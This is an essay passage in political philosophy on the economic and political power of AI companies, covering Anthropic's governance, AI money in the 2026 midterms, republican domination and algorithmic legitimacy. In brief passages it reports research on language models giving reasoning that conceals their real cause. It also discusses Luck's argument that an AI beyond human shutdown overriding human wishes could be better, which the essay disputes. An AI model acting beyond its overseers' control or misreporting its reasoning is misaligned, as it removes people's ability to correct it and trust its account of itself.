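The owners of the data centres profit from Anthropic too. A preliminary filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Both also rent computing power to Anthropic. In the first nine months of 2026, 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which take a fee. So a large part of what customers pay for Claude goes to companies that own chips.

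However, those stakes carry almost no votes. Anthropic created a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and gave it to a company called Founder LLC. That company has seven members, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic before the offering, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. A separate trust also has a role in governing the board. The second claim is therefore well supported for income from AI, but the distribution of that income doesn't reliably show who makes the decisions.

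### Does wealth buy influence?

The best-known evidence for the third claim comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 questions from US opinion surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it, and checked whether the government made it within four years.

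The government adopted a policy change about 18% of the time when only a fifth of affluent citizens favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four-fifths did. Organised interest groups also had a clear effect. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the influence of affluent citizens and interest groups, the views of middle-income citizens made almost no difference.

Critics replied that the middle class and the affluent usually want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) used simulated data to show that the original method tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens, partly because the two groups' opinions move together so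 closely. Gilens and Page answer that people have no real influence of their own if they get what they want only because richer people want it too.

That answer is right about what influence means, but it doesn't justify the size of the estimate. The study also provides little evidence about billionaires, because a household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, far too little to finance a political campaign. Gilens and Page's result for interest groups is probably more relevant to AI companies than their result for the affluent.

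Companies can also influence governments without giving money to anyone. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position because private firms decide where to invest and whom to hire, while voters blame governments when jobs disappear. Officials can't order a company to build a factory, so they try to offer conditions that attract it. A minister may drop a tax plan for fear of losing investment, even if no lobbyist has asked for the change. Political scientists call this the structural power of business.

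AI companies have a good deal of leverage over governments while the boom lasts. Herbst cites a Federal Reserve report from November 2026 that puts the largest US banks' exposure to big technology companies, data-centre developers and related borrowers at close to $1 trillion. A government that caused a crash in AI investment would damage its own banks. Drawing on the European Commission adviser Paul Nemitz, Veitch (2025) adds in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that large firms can cross borders easily while enforcement agencies can't, and that governments buy security and surveillance systems from the companies they are supposed to supervise. Companies' threats to leave have limits because they can't move a finished data centre. But chips need replacing within years, and Trammell and Patel note that investors can shift capital abroad by making their new investments there.

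Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argue in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020) that platforms also draw strength from consumers who rely on them every day and may side with them against regulators. In 2015, when New York's mayor wanted to limit the growth of ride-hailing, Uber added a feature to its app that showed customers the long waits they could expect. Many complained to the city, which shelved the plan, though it imposed a cap three years later. Culpepper and Thelen also argue that this alliance weakens when people's concerns as citizens, such as privacy, conflict with their convenience as customers.

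This suggests that popular chatbots could protect their makers from some rules but not others. A law that made a favourite chatbot worse would probably annoy its users. But a limit on a data centre could help residents avoid higher electricity bills without losing access to anything, and voters backed such limits in nearly every local ballot on the subject in November 2026.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

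The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first large test of AI money in politics. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their advertising with candidates. Leading the Future, the main industry network, wanted light regulation and a national law overriding state AI rules. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not go to elections.

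The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

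A group's overall win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because it can back candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI groups took as a model, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. AI and crypto groups together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided (White, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, 2026), although crypto groups had spent about twice as much as AI groups over the whole campaign.

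These results count against the simple idea that AI companies can buy the Congress they want, but they are an imperfect test of the third claim. Democrats won almost everywhere, so many of the Republicans the industry backed would have lost however much it spent. Hashim (2026) judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but a voter can call several issues major and still vote as they usually do.

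The industry's side was also outspent. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts $27.9 million from the industry's super PACs and $44.4 million from groups that favoured AI safety or opposed the industry. Stan's total for AI super PACs, from a different tracker, is higher, at $79 million. Some of the other side's money came from people who had grown rich at an AI company, so AI wealth funded both sides.

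Votes are also the hardest thing to influence with money. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that companies do best on technical questions that few voters follow, and worst when the public is paying attention, as it was in 2026. Money given to a safe incumbent may still benefit the donor later, when a committee drafts a definition or an exemption that no newspaper covers, and election results can't measure that benefit.

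### A comparison with the railways

In *AI's railroad to corruption* (*Prospect*, November 2026), Ethan Zuckerman compares the AI boom with the building of the US railways. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that US spending on AI data centres will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, about 3.63% of GDP a year. The railways took 2.24% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890. The railway boom made a few industrialists extremely rich, and their trusts (alliances that set monopoly prices) often survived because they bribed politicians. Zuckerman fears that AI, which also needs enormous capital before it pays off, could corrupt American democracy similarly.

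The comparison with the railways is useful because it gives a real case of expensive infrastructure leading to private fortunes and then to political favours. The spending figures are less impressive than they look, because the computing figure is largely a forecast, while the railway figure records money already spent, and the railways kept up their pace for much longer. Railway spending at 2.24% of GDP a year for twenty years adds up to about 45% of a year's GDP, while computing spending at 3.63% for eight years comes to 29%.

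Railways and AI computing power also give their owners different kinds of power over customers. A railway line could last for decades, and a farmer might have only one within reach. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so an owner has to keep buying them to stay ahead, and many customers can switch to another model, including an open-weight one. But a railway could only carry a farmer's grain, while an AI company may also influence what its customers read, including what they read about the company. Zuckerman also worries about this hidden influence, and the history of railways doesn't help us estimate it.

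Farmers organised through a movement called the Grange, and in the 1870s they won laws in several midwestern states limiting what railways and grain warehouses could charge. The Supreme Court upheld such limits in 1877, and Congress created a federal regulator ten years later. *AI Needs a Grange* (Lehrer and de Quesada Covey, 2026) recommends the movement as a model for communities facing AI. But the farmers shared a complaint about freight rates, while people who dislike AI have complaints as different as electricity prices, copyright and lost jobs. This may make it harder for them to agree on a law.

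### What is wrong with turning money into power

Even if all three claims are true, a further argument is needed to show that anyone has been wronged. Richer people can also afford better holidays, and few consider that a threat to democracy.

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished monopoly from dominance. A group has a monopoly of a valuable good if it keeps the good from everyone else. A good is dominant if having it lets people get many other kinds of goods, such as political office, better schooling or lenient treatment in court. Most campaigns for equality attack monopoly and try to spread the good around. Walzer thought they should attack dominance instead, because attacking monopoly would require the state to keep stepping in as new monopolies formed, and people would then fight over control of the state. In his view, one person may own far more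 than another as long as the money can't buy things that a society distributes for other reasons, such as political power.

In computing, this distinction separates two policies that people often treat as one. Breaking Google into five companies would reduce its monopoly over chips, but the owners of all five could still fund candidates. A strict limit on political spending would make their money less dominant in politics without changing who owns the chips.

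Walzer's argument depends on what a society understands political power to be for, and people within a society disagree about that. Ronald Dworkin raised this objection when the book came out. The disagreement has legal consequences in the United States, where the Supreme Court in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) treated spending on political messages as a form of speech and rejected equalising citizens' influence as a reason to limit that spending.

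John Rawls thought the court had made a serious mistake, for a reason that doesn't rest on local understandings. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that a just society must guarantee the "fair value" of the political liberties, such as the rights to vote, run for office and speak about politics. Citizens with similar abilities and motivation should have roughly equal chances to influence policy, whatever their social class. He didn't ask this for other freedoms. A rich congregation's splendid church doesn't make a poor congregation's worship less free, but people compete for political influence. Seats and public attention are limited, so when one side can buy more of them, the other side's rights are worth less even though the law hasn't changed.

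Rawls's principle connects the third claim to the conclusion. It also answers the objection that rich donors on opposite sides cancel each other out. Leading the Future and Public First may have offset each other's advertising in New York, but a voter with no money had no comparable way to decide what the contest would be about. Rawls asked for roughly equal opportunity to influence politics, not identical influence, and popular writers and union leaders also have more than an equal share. The principle alone doesn't specify how much inequality is too much, so someone has to decide.

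Limits on donations would also leave companies' structural power intact, since a company can threaten to invest elsewhere without donating anything. Rawls's *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) favours spreading the ownership of capital widely, so that a small part of society can't control the economy and, through it, politics. Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion from economics. They think redistribution could become easier in an automated democracy, because the government would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to motivate them to work. Others doubt that citizens would keep enough bargaining power to insist on redistribution.

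Some governments may try to spread ownership through public wealth funds. But even if every American household received Anthropic shares, the seven members of Founder LLC would still have 50.1% of the votes.

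## Domination, or power that is wrong even when used well

The seven people who control most of Anthropic's votes may use them wisely for decades, and a cloud company may never treat a customer badly. Republicans in political philosophy (the name comes from ancient Rome, not the US party) think people who depend on these companies could still object, because they would be relying on someone else's goodwill.

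### The kindly master

In the republican tradition, domination means being subject to another's power to interfere without having adequate control over that power. The standard example is a slave whose kind owner lets him work, travel and marry as he likes. Republicans consider it absurd to call this slave free, since he does as he likes only with permission. He would count as free if freedom meant non-interference, so that people are free when nobody stops them or is likely to stop them. In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) takes the republican idea from the Romans, who contrasted the *servus*, dependent on a master's will, with the *liber*, who could choose without anyone's permission.

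In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) define a person, A, as free in a choice insofar as no other individual or organised group, B, can deliberately interfere with it in an uncontrolled way. Interference includes blocking or penalising an option, threatening to do so, or deceiving A about it. B's power is uncontrolled unless something other than B's own restraint would protect A even if B turned hostile. Republicans disagree about whether A must exercise the control personally or whether courts and constitutions can do it on A's behalf.

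Interference doesn't dominate a person who controls it. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) recounts Pettit's example of a man who wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and asks the friend to return it only on a day's notice. When the friend makes him wait, the friend is interfering, but on terms the man set. Republicans similarly defend laws when citizens control the government that makes them.

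Nobody can have complete protection, and Pettit doesn't ask for it. He is mainly concerned with protecting the basic liberties, which are choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking, associating, moving house and making contracts. Under his "eyeball test", people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference.

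### A hospital that runs on one company's model

Applied to computing power, the argument has four steps:

1. People and organisations need a service that runs on somebody else's chips or model.
2. The supplier can withdraw or alter the service at will.
3. Those affected cannot control that decision.
4. Being exposed to such a power is a wrong in itself, even if the supplier never uses it.

Suppose a hospital uses one company's model to sort arriving patients by urgency, check prescriptions and draft notes, and no longer employs enough people to do this work by hand. If the supplier ended the service tonight, patients would wait longer tomorrow. The supplier could also replace the model with a version that ranks patients differently, and the hospital might not notice for weeks. A doctor who found a flaw in the model might hesitate to make it public, which is the sort of deference the eyeball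 test is meant to detect.

Pettit thinks the domination of an organisation such as the hospital matters only through its effect on individuals, so the complaint belongs to the patients and staff. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that AI systems in medicine, finance, courts and public administration have uncontrolled power over people's basic liberties. Someone who doesn't get the care they need, for example, may be unable to find a job. Explaining a model's decisions wouldn't remove this power. Maas compares such explanations to a dictator telling his subjects when and why he will interfere with them, which doesn't make them any freer.

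Pettit counts only knowing interference, so an update that accidentally ranks elderly patients too low is a malfunction. The supplier's freedom to impose updates without asking can still be a dominating power. To have such power, an agent must also know that it has the means to interfere. A developer whose model reaches the hospital through several intermediaries might not know that the hospital exists, and would then have less power over it, in Pettit's sense, than the cloud company that bills the hospital.

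### Aytac's argument about social media

In *Digital Domination*, Aytac (2022) makes the most detailed case along these lines against technology companies, though it is about social media. Pettit's theory relies on citizens to keep the state in check by noticing bad decisions, arguing about them and organising protests. Much of this now happens on a few platforms, such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X). Aytac argues that the platforms' owners dominate people as citizens in two ways.

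The first is moderation, in which platforms remove posts and suspend accounts under rules that leave a lot to the company's judgement, such as those on hate speech. In 2020 Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston non-profit, after it posted support for the Black Lives Matter movement. For Aytac, it makes no difference whether moderators usually decide well, because users have no control over the moderators' decisions.

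The second is ranking, which leaves a post online but determines who sees it. Citizens can reason with their opponents, confront them, or do some of both, and Aytac thinks the choice should be theirs. Someone might refuse to debate racism politely but want a careful discussion of euthanasia. Software that rewards outrage makes the careful discussion harder. According to *Flood the Zone with Shit* (2025), Facebook at one point gave emoji reactions such as "angry" up to five times the weight of a "like", and its own research found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Aytac objects to the loss of choice more than to the outrage, so an algorithm that kept like-minded people apart and made everyone deliberate would also count as domination.

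The evidence for the second way is weaker. Studies differ on how far algorithms create echo chambers, and Aytac accepts that the effect may be limited to some users.

Pettit separates private domination, such as by a spouse or an employer, from public domination by the state, and expects the state to deal with the private kind. Aytac calls the platforms' power "quasi-public" because private companies hold it but it is power over people's choices as citizens. A corporate lobbyist resembles someone who persuades a master to mistreat a slave, while a platform is like a second master. On this view, leaving the remedy entirely to the state is risky because the platforms affect the politics that direct the state.

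One objection is that social media gave ordinary people far more ways to be heard. Aytac replies that a loan also gives the borrower more options, but the lender can still dominate the borrower afterwards. Users can't easily leave a platform because its value comes from everyone else being on it.

That last point applies poorly to chatbots, because a person who switches from ChatGPT to Claude may lose saved conversations and some habits, but not an audience. The same is true of moderation, since a user whose chatbot refuses to draft a political leaflet can write the leaflet and post it anyway. The first argument fits cloud companies better. Amazon's decision to stop hosting Parler affected everyone who used that network.

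The point about ranking applies better to chatbots, at least in part. A chatbot's summary of a bill includes some points and omits others, and the reader can't easily see what it left out. But Aytac says that newspapers and broadcasters don't dominate their audiences, however much they harm political equality, because they don't regulate what citizens say to one another. By that standard, a chatbot that answers questions resembles a newspaper, while one that filters or rewrites letters to a member of parliament is much more like a platform.

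### Leaving the supplier or binding it

The hospital might escape the supplier's power by switching to a rival. If it could switch overnight, the supplier would have hardly any power over it. In practice, it would depend on the old supplier while it tested the new model and retrained its staff. Switching to a rival with the same terms would also leave the hospital subject to another company's will, just as a slave who could choose a new owner every year would still have an owner, even if he would probably be treated better.

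An open-weight model is a better exit, because the hospital would have its own copy. The hospital could probably tolerate being a few months behind the closed models, and if it had to rent chips, it could move the model between cloud companies. For an ordinary hospital, keeping a tested open-weight model in reserve would answer much of the argument. A reserve model wouldn't help a customer that needs the newest model or more chips than anyone else will rent out.

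A contract could limit the supplier's discretion, for instance by requiring a year's notice before withdrawal and the hospital's consent to any change in the model. Republican theorists would ask whether the contract would still protect the hospital if the supplier badly wanted to leave. If damages are capped at three months' fees, the supplier can pay them and go, so the contract makes interference more expensive but doesn't prevent it. A court order to keep the service running would protect the hospital better. Either way, patients would have to rely on the hospital to enforce the contract, because they aren't parties to it.

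Pettit has more faith in law than Aytac does. He compares good laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being there, whether or not the person knows about them. Aytac objects that vague rules leave companies to interpret their own duties, and that technology changes faster than legislation. Maas wants the law to give citizens a say in how these systems work that developers can't ignore, since developers can otherwise hear people out and then do as they planned. Vagueness is a serious problem for a rule on hate speech, but a duty to keep a hospital's AI service running for twelve months is fairly easy to write down and check. Law can therefore deal with the power to withdraw a model more easily than with the power to alter its output.

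### If interference is very unlikely

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a version of freedom as non-interference that they think can explain what is wrong with the slave's position. They measure freedom by the combinations of actions that other people leave open, and by how likely those combinations are to stay open. The kindly master's slave probably can't insult his owner and then go to market unpunished, so he is less free than he looks. Similarly, a hospital that can't both criticise its supplier and keep the service has lost a combination of options. On this account, the concept of domination adds nothing to the explanation. The account also implies that the hospital has lost almost no freedom if the supplier would almost certainly never interfere, whatever the hospital did.

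Republicans can answer with a distinction that Pettit draws in reply to another critic, between what is possible *for* an existing agent and the mere possibility *that* one will appear. Two hospitals might each have a 1% chance a year of losing their model. The first hospital's supplier may withdraw the model at will. The second's supplier is firmly bound to provide it, but unknown criminals might one day break into the system. The risk is the same, but only the first hospital needs somebody's permission to carry on. Lovett and Pettit point out that republicans still care about probability, because they want interference to be as unlikely as possible if the powerful party turns hostile.

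Carter and Kramer can account for most of what is bad about the hospital's position, including the doctor's silence. Their only real disagreement with republicans is about a supplier that would never interfere, whatever the hospital did. It is hard to be sure any company is like that, since managers leave and companies change hands. Even a 1% chance of interference each year becomes about an 18% chance over twenty years. Someone who cares only about non-interference therefore has good reason to want most of the protections republicans want.

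### The coalition objection

Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible. He imagines three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to interfere alone, but any two could together, and all three happen to be kind. If goodwill doesn't count as protection, the three masters dominate the slave. But everybody who lives among other people is in much the same position, because some group could always combine against any individual.

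The state can't solve this, because on Pettit's theory it dominates its citizens unless they can join together to resist it. Simpson argues that citizens who can do that can also join together against any one person. He concludes that freedom depends partly on other people's virtue, which Pettit's theory was meant to rule out.

Lovett and Pettit answer that a collection of people doesn't have an ability merely because its members could develop one. Suppose two neighbours would each like to attack a woman who jogs through the park, but neither could do it alone. Unless each knows what the other wants and they have some plan for meeting, they can't attack her, so they don't dominate her. In the segregated American South, by contrast, if each white customer in a café knew that the others would help throw out a Black customer, they dominated him even while they let him drink his coffee. Citizens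 who are used to resisting abuses of power can expect others to join a protest, but a person who proposed attacking a random neighbour would expect others to condemn the idea.

This reply probably answers the objection that the theory makes freedom impossible, but it is less convincing about the three masters, who might need only one conversation to become a threat. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave might well have reason to fear them, but describe this as fear of a domination that hasn't begun. Simpson's view that the slave is already unfree seems at least as plausible.

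The largest cloud companies have more in common with the three masters than with strangers in a park. There are few of them, they watch each other closely, and a customer that all of them refused would have trouble finding enough chips elsewhere. They may not need to coordinate, since Amazon, Apple and Google could each decide separately to drop Parler. Laws that forbid rivals to agree on a boycott make a joint refusal harder, and Lovett and Pettit want governments to raise such barriers to cooperation.

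### Domination without a dominator, or by a machine

A hospital might also lose its model because a chip shortage has tripled the price, though nobody chose to cut it off. For Lovett and Pettit, only agents dominate in the basic sense. Laws and customs dominate in a derived sense, when they give somebody the power to dominate. Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act helped maintain the slaveholders' power and shared responsibility for it. More radical republicans put social structure first. For example, Pettit thinks that a mugger with a lucky opportunity dominates the victim, while the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke denies this because no lasting social arrangement supports the mugger's power.

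A complaint can be valid even when nobody is to blame, though. Pettit says that when a new technology makes people's skills worthless, they can complain to the state, because it can put things right even if nobody meant any harm. That also seems the best way to treat the chip shortage. Calling the shortage domination would shift attention to finding someone who holds power over the hospital, rather than getting it the chips it needs.

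Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit is answering, thinks the deeper wrong is inferiority to another person, and that ranking a person below a company is a category mistake. If so, patients could complain only about the individuals who run the supplier. But on Kolodny's account, as Pettit reads it, a powerful person can end the inferiority by declining to use or welcome the power, which would excuse a kindly master too easily.

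Whether an AI system could dominate depends on what counts as an agent. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it reliably achieves a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He applies this test to town councils and lifeguards, but software that carries out long tasks by itself could also pass. To dominate, the software would also need to be aware of its power and able to use it more or less at will. The hospital's model probably can't use its power at will, because its supplier can retrain it or switch it off. As long as the supplier has that control, the supplier dominates, not the model.

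Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, considers a machine that nobody could switch off. Some philosophers object that even a friendly AI far more intelligent than people would keep them as pets. Luck accepts that it would dominate them but doubts that this must be bad, because the same argument would give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, and because parents rightly have some uncontrolled power over their children. Luck also imagines a corrupt future humanity that is about to attack any alien civilisation that has, or will soon have, an AI as powerful as its own, but humanity's AI stops the attack. Luck considers this future better than one in which the AI can't act against human wishes, and concludes that people should perhaps want as much freedom as is compatible with being stopped for the right reasons.

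Luck isn't confident that a real system would be the right kind of agent, and the story avoids the difficulty by assuming that the AI judges correctly. A defender of the kindly master could assume the same of the master. Nobody could overrule the AI if it were wrong, whereas courts can remove children from abusive parents, and children eventually grow up.

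## Who may exercise this power and to whom they must answer

A judge can send someone to prison, and most people accept this if the law is just, the trial is fair and the judge holds the office properly. Lazar asks the same three questions about the power to govern others through software: what ends it serves, how its holder uses it, and who has the right to hold it.

A company might meet the first standard by training its chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes. The second standard, procedural legitimacy, requires rules that bind the company and let people challenge its decisions. The third is authority, the right to govern. Lazar thinks it can come only from the community that lives under the power, through democratic procedures. Other philosophers often call authority "legitimacy" too.

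Showing that such power does more good than harm isn't enough to justify it. Even a ruler who decides well leaves everyone else exposed to a bad decision, stands above them, and denies them a say in the rules they share. Lazar makes exceptions for grave emergencies, but thinks they should be rare.

Facebook's Oversight Board is an example of a body that makes good decisions without authority. Facebook set it up in 2020 to hear appeals about the company's decisions on posts. In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol, but it said Facebook's rules didn't provide for indefinite suspensions and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Lazar finds the board's decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But Facebook chose to create the board, and the people whose posts it judges never gave it the job and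 can't take it away.

Lazar agrees that the standards should depend on the stakes. A company that can close someone's account has less power over that person than a state that can imprison them, but he points out that small effects on billions of people add up. He also distinguishes governing, which means settling, applying and enforcing a community's rules, from ordinary influence, such as targeted advertising. Governing, which includes deciding whose post breaks the rules, needs more justification.

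### Why software strains the usual accounts

Political philosophers developed most theories of authority for states that govern by law. These theories address what entitles a state to threaten punishment and whether people have a duty to obey. Lazar tests them on an imaginary virtual world, Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes every forbidden act impossible. Nobody can steal, and messages that break the designers' rules never arrive. The designers don't need threats, and a duty to obey makes no sense where nobody can disobey. The residents could still ask what gave the designers the right to choose the rules. Lazar concludes that authority is basically a right to govern, which gives other people a duty not to resist.

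Fair procedure also depends on how law works. A government that relies on people to follow the law has to tell them what the law is, and people who know it can criticise it or openly break it in protest. Lazar calls these "accidental virtues", benefits that arise from a practical limitation. Insurance has one too, because lucky customers have to share the costs of unlucky ones as long as nobody can predict who will fall ill. Accurate genetic tests could end that. Software can enforce a rule that nobody has announced, so its owner has to add openness and room for protest on purpose.

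Chatbots make this harder because the model interprets its own principles. Claude's first "constitution" drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and it didn't rank its principles. Someone appoints officials and can hold them to account if they abuse their discretion, but Lazar sees no equivalent for a model. Anthropic has since published a longer constitution that ranks its priorities, so part of this criticism is out of date, but the model still interprets the principles.

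Many liberals also want governments to stay neutral between reasonable ways of life. This is fairly easy in law, because a parliament can choose not to legislate on how people should worship. Lazar argues that a platform's designers can't abstain in this way, because users can only do what the designers have built, and the designers must also decide which posts appear first. Platforms with hardly any rules also tend to fill up with abuse.

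The point about neutrality fits social media better than chatbots. Developers don't design each thing a language model can do, and they often discover its abilities after training, so a use is possible until someone blocks it, much as an act is legal until a law forbids it. Lazar would answer that leaving a known use available is also a choice. That is fair for bomb recipes, but a developer whose chatbot drafts sermons for any religion hasn't taken sides between religions.

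### Accountability and where it breaks down

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor has to explain its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes safety reports has explained some of its conduct, but it isn't accountable in this sense unless somebody can judge the reports and act on them.

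Trade secret law can keep people from learning how software assessed them. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his score from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Loomis couldn't find out how the software had weighed the information about him, because its maker kept that secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, though it required warnings about the software's limits.

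European law protects trade secrets less. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose.

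Legislators can't make the models themselves understandable so easily. Engineers can read every number in a large model and still not know why it gave a particular answer, and the model's own explanation is unreliable. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Miles Turpin and colleagues, 2023) gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

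Judgement fails when there are too many decisions to review. By the end of 2021, Meta's Oversight Board had received more than a million appeals and published about 20 decisions. Even if it had published a hundred times as many, it would have settled only about one appeal in 500. Lazar notes that some systems, such as image generators, apply ambiguous terms of service automatically and offer no recourse. Instead of reviewing every decision, a forum can check samples, as auditors do with company accounts, but a fast system may repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone checks.

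When several firms share responsibility for an AI system, all of them may escape the consequences of its errors. If a hospital's AI ranked a patient too low, the hospital could blame its software vendor, the vendor could blame the model's developer, and the developer might reply that its terms ruled out medical use. Courts can prevent some of this by holding one party responsible. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a bereaved customer about discounted fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Making the hospital liable would give patients someone to sue, but it would improve the model only if the hospital had leverage over the developer.

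### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher has a deeper worry about public decisions, such as those of courts and government agencies. His paper *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), whose title means rule by algorithm, argues roughly as follows:

1. A public decision-making procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms makes it harder for people to do either.
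3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher modelled his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, which is that even if some people know best, others can reasonably refuse to accept them as rulers. Danaher's argument therefore applies even to an algorithm that makes better decisions than any official.

One reply is that a government agency could tell applicants which facts counted against them, let them correct mistakes, and have an official reconsider the case. Human institutions are often opaque too. Juries, for example, deliberate in secret and usually give no reasons. Danaher doubts that human review will be enough, because reviewers will find algorithms harder to understand as they become more complex, and will have good reason to defer to algorithms that are usually right.

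The first premise is too strong. Hardly anyone understands a central bank's forecasting models, but an elected government can appoint the bank's governors and rewrite its mandate. People need to understand and influence the decision to use a system and the aims it serves, but they don't need to understand each calculation. A government that could explain what its benefits software was meant to reward, test the results and stop using it would keep most of its legitimacy.

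Individual appeals can't provide all of this. A claimant can show that the software got her income wrong, but the official who hears her appeal can't decide that income should count for less.

### Should AI be democratised?

Calls to "democratise" AI often concern who should make these larger decisions, but companies also use the word to mean selling more subscriptions. *Democratising AI* (Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings: giving more people access to AI (use), letting more people build or adapt it (development), sharing the profits more widely (profits), and giving more people influence over decisions about AI (governance). These aims can conflict. For example, a developer that releases an open-weight model widens use and development, but it also overrides the public if most citizens think the model is too dangerous to release.

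In *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice* (2020), Annette Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim argue for democratic governance because apparently technical choices are often moral and political, so developers shouldn't make them alone. For example, ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk much more often than white defendants. Its maker answered that a high score meant about the same risk for both groups.

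Both can be true. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another will reoffend. In each group, the software flags 70% of those who will reoffend, and 70% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 35 | 14 |
| Flagged wrongly | 15 of 50 (30%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

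The software is equally accurate for both groups by two measures, yet an innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. When groups reoffend at different rates, only perfect prediction could make all three measures equal. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters most, or decide not to use the software, and skill in statistics doesn't give anyone a special right to make that choice.

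Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) argues that much of AI, perhaps including a company's spam filter, doesn't need public authorisation, and that existing institutions already govern much of the rest. Participation also takes time and money, which creates new injustices, and participants can overlook moral problems that aren't popular causes. Himmelreich thinks participation is the wrong response to injustice. This seems right at least where a majority is content with a system that treats a minority badly. He would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

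Himmelreich is persuasive about participation, but existing institutions make it redundant only if they make the decisions. A state legislature could ban COMPAS, and voters can blame it for not doing so. But no legislature chose most of what ChatGPT refuses to do for about a billion users, and none represents them all. On the other side, showing that a choice involves values doesn't show that everyone must help make it, because citizens leave most such choices to representatives. The two positions are compatible if democratic governance means that a body answerable to the public can set and change the rules, whether or not citizens' panels also advise it.

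### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

By that standard, an elected government should have a strong claim to overrule a company. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to overrule Anthropic on military uses of Claude.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

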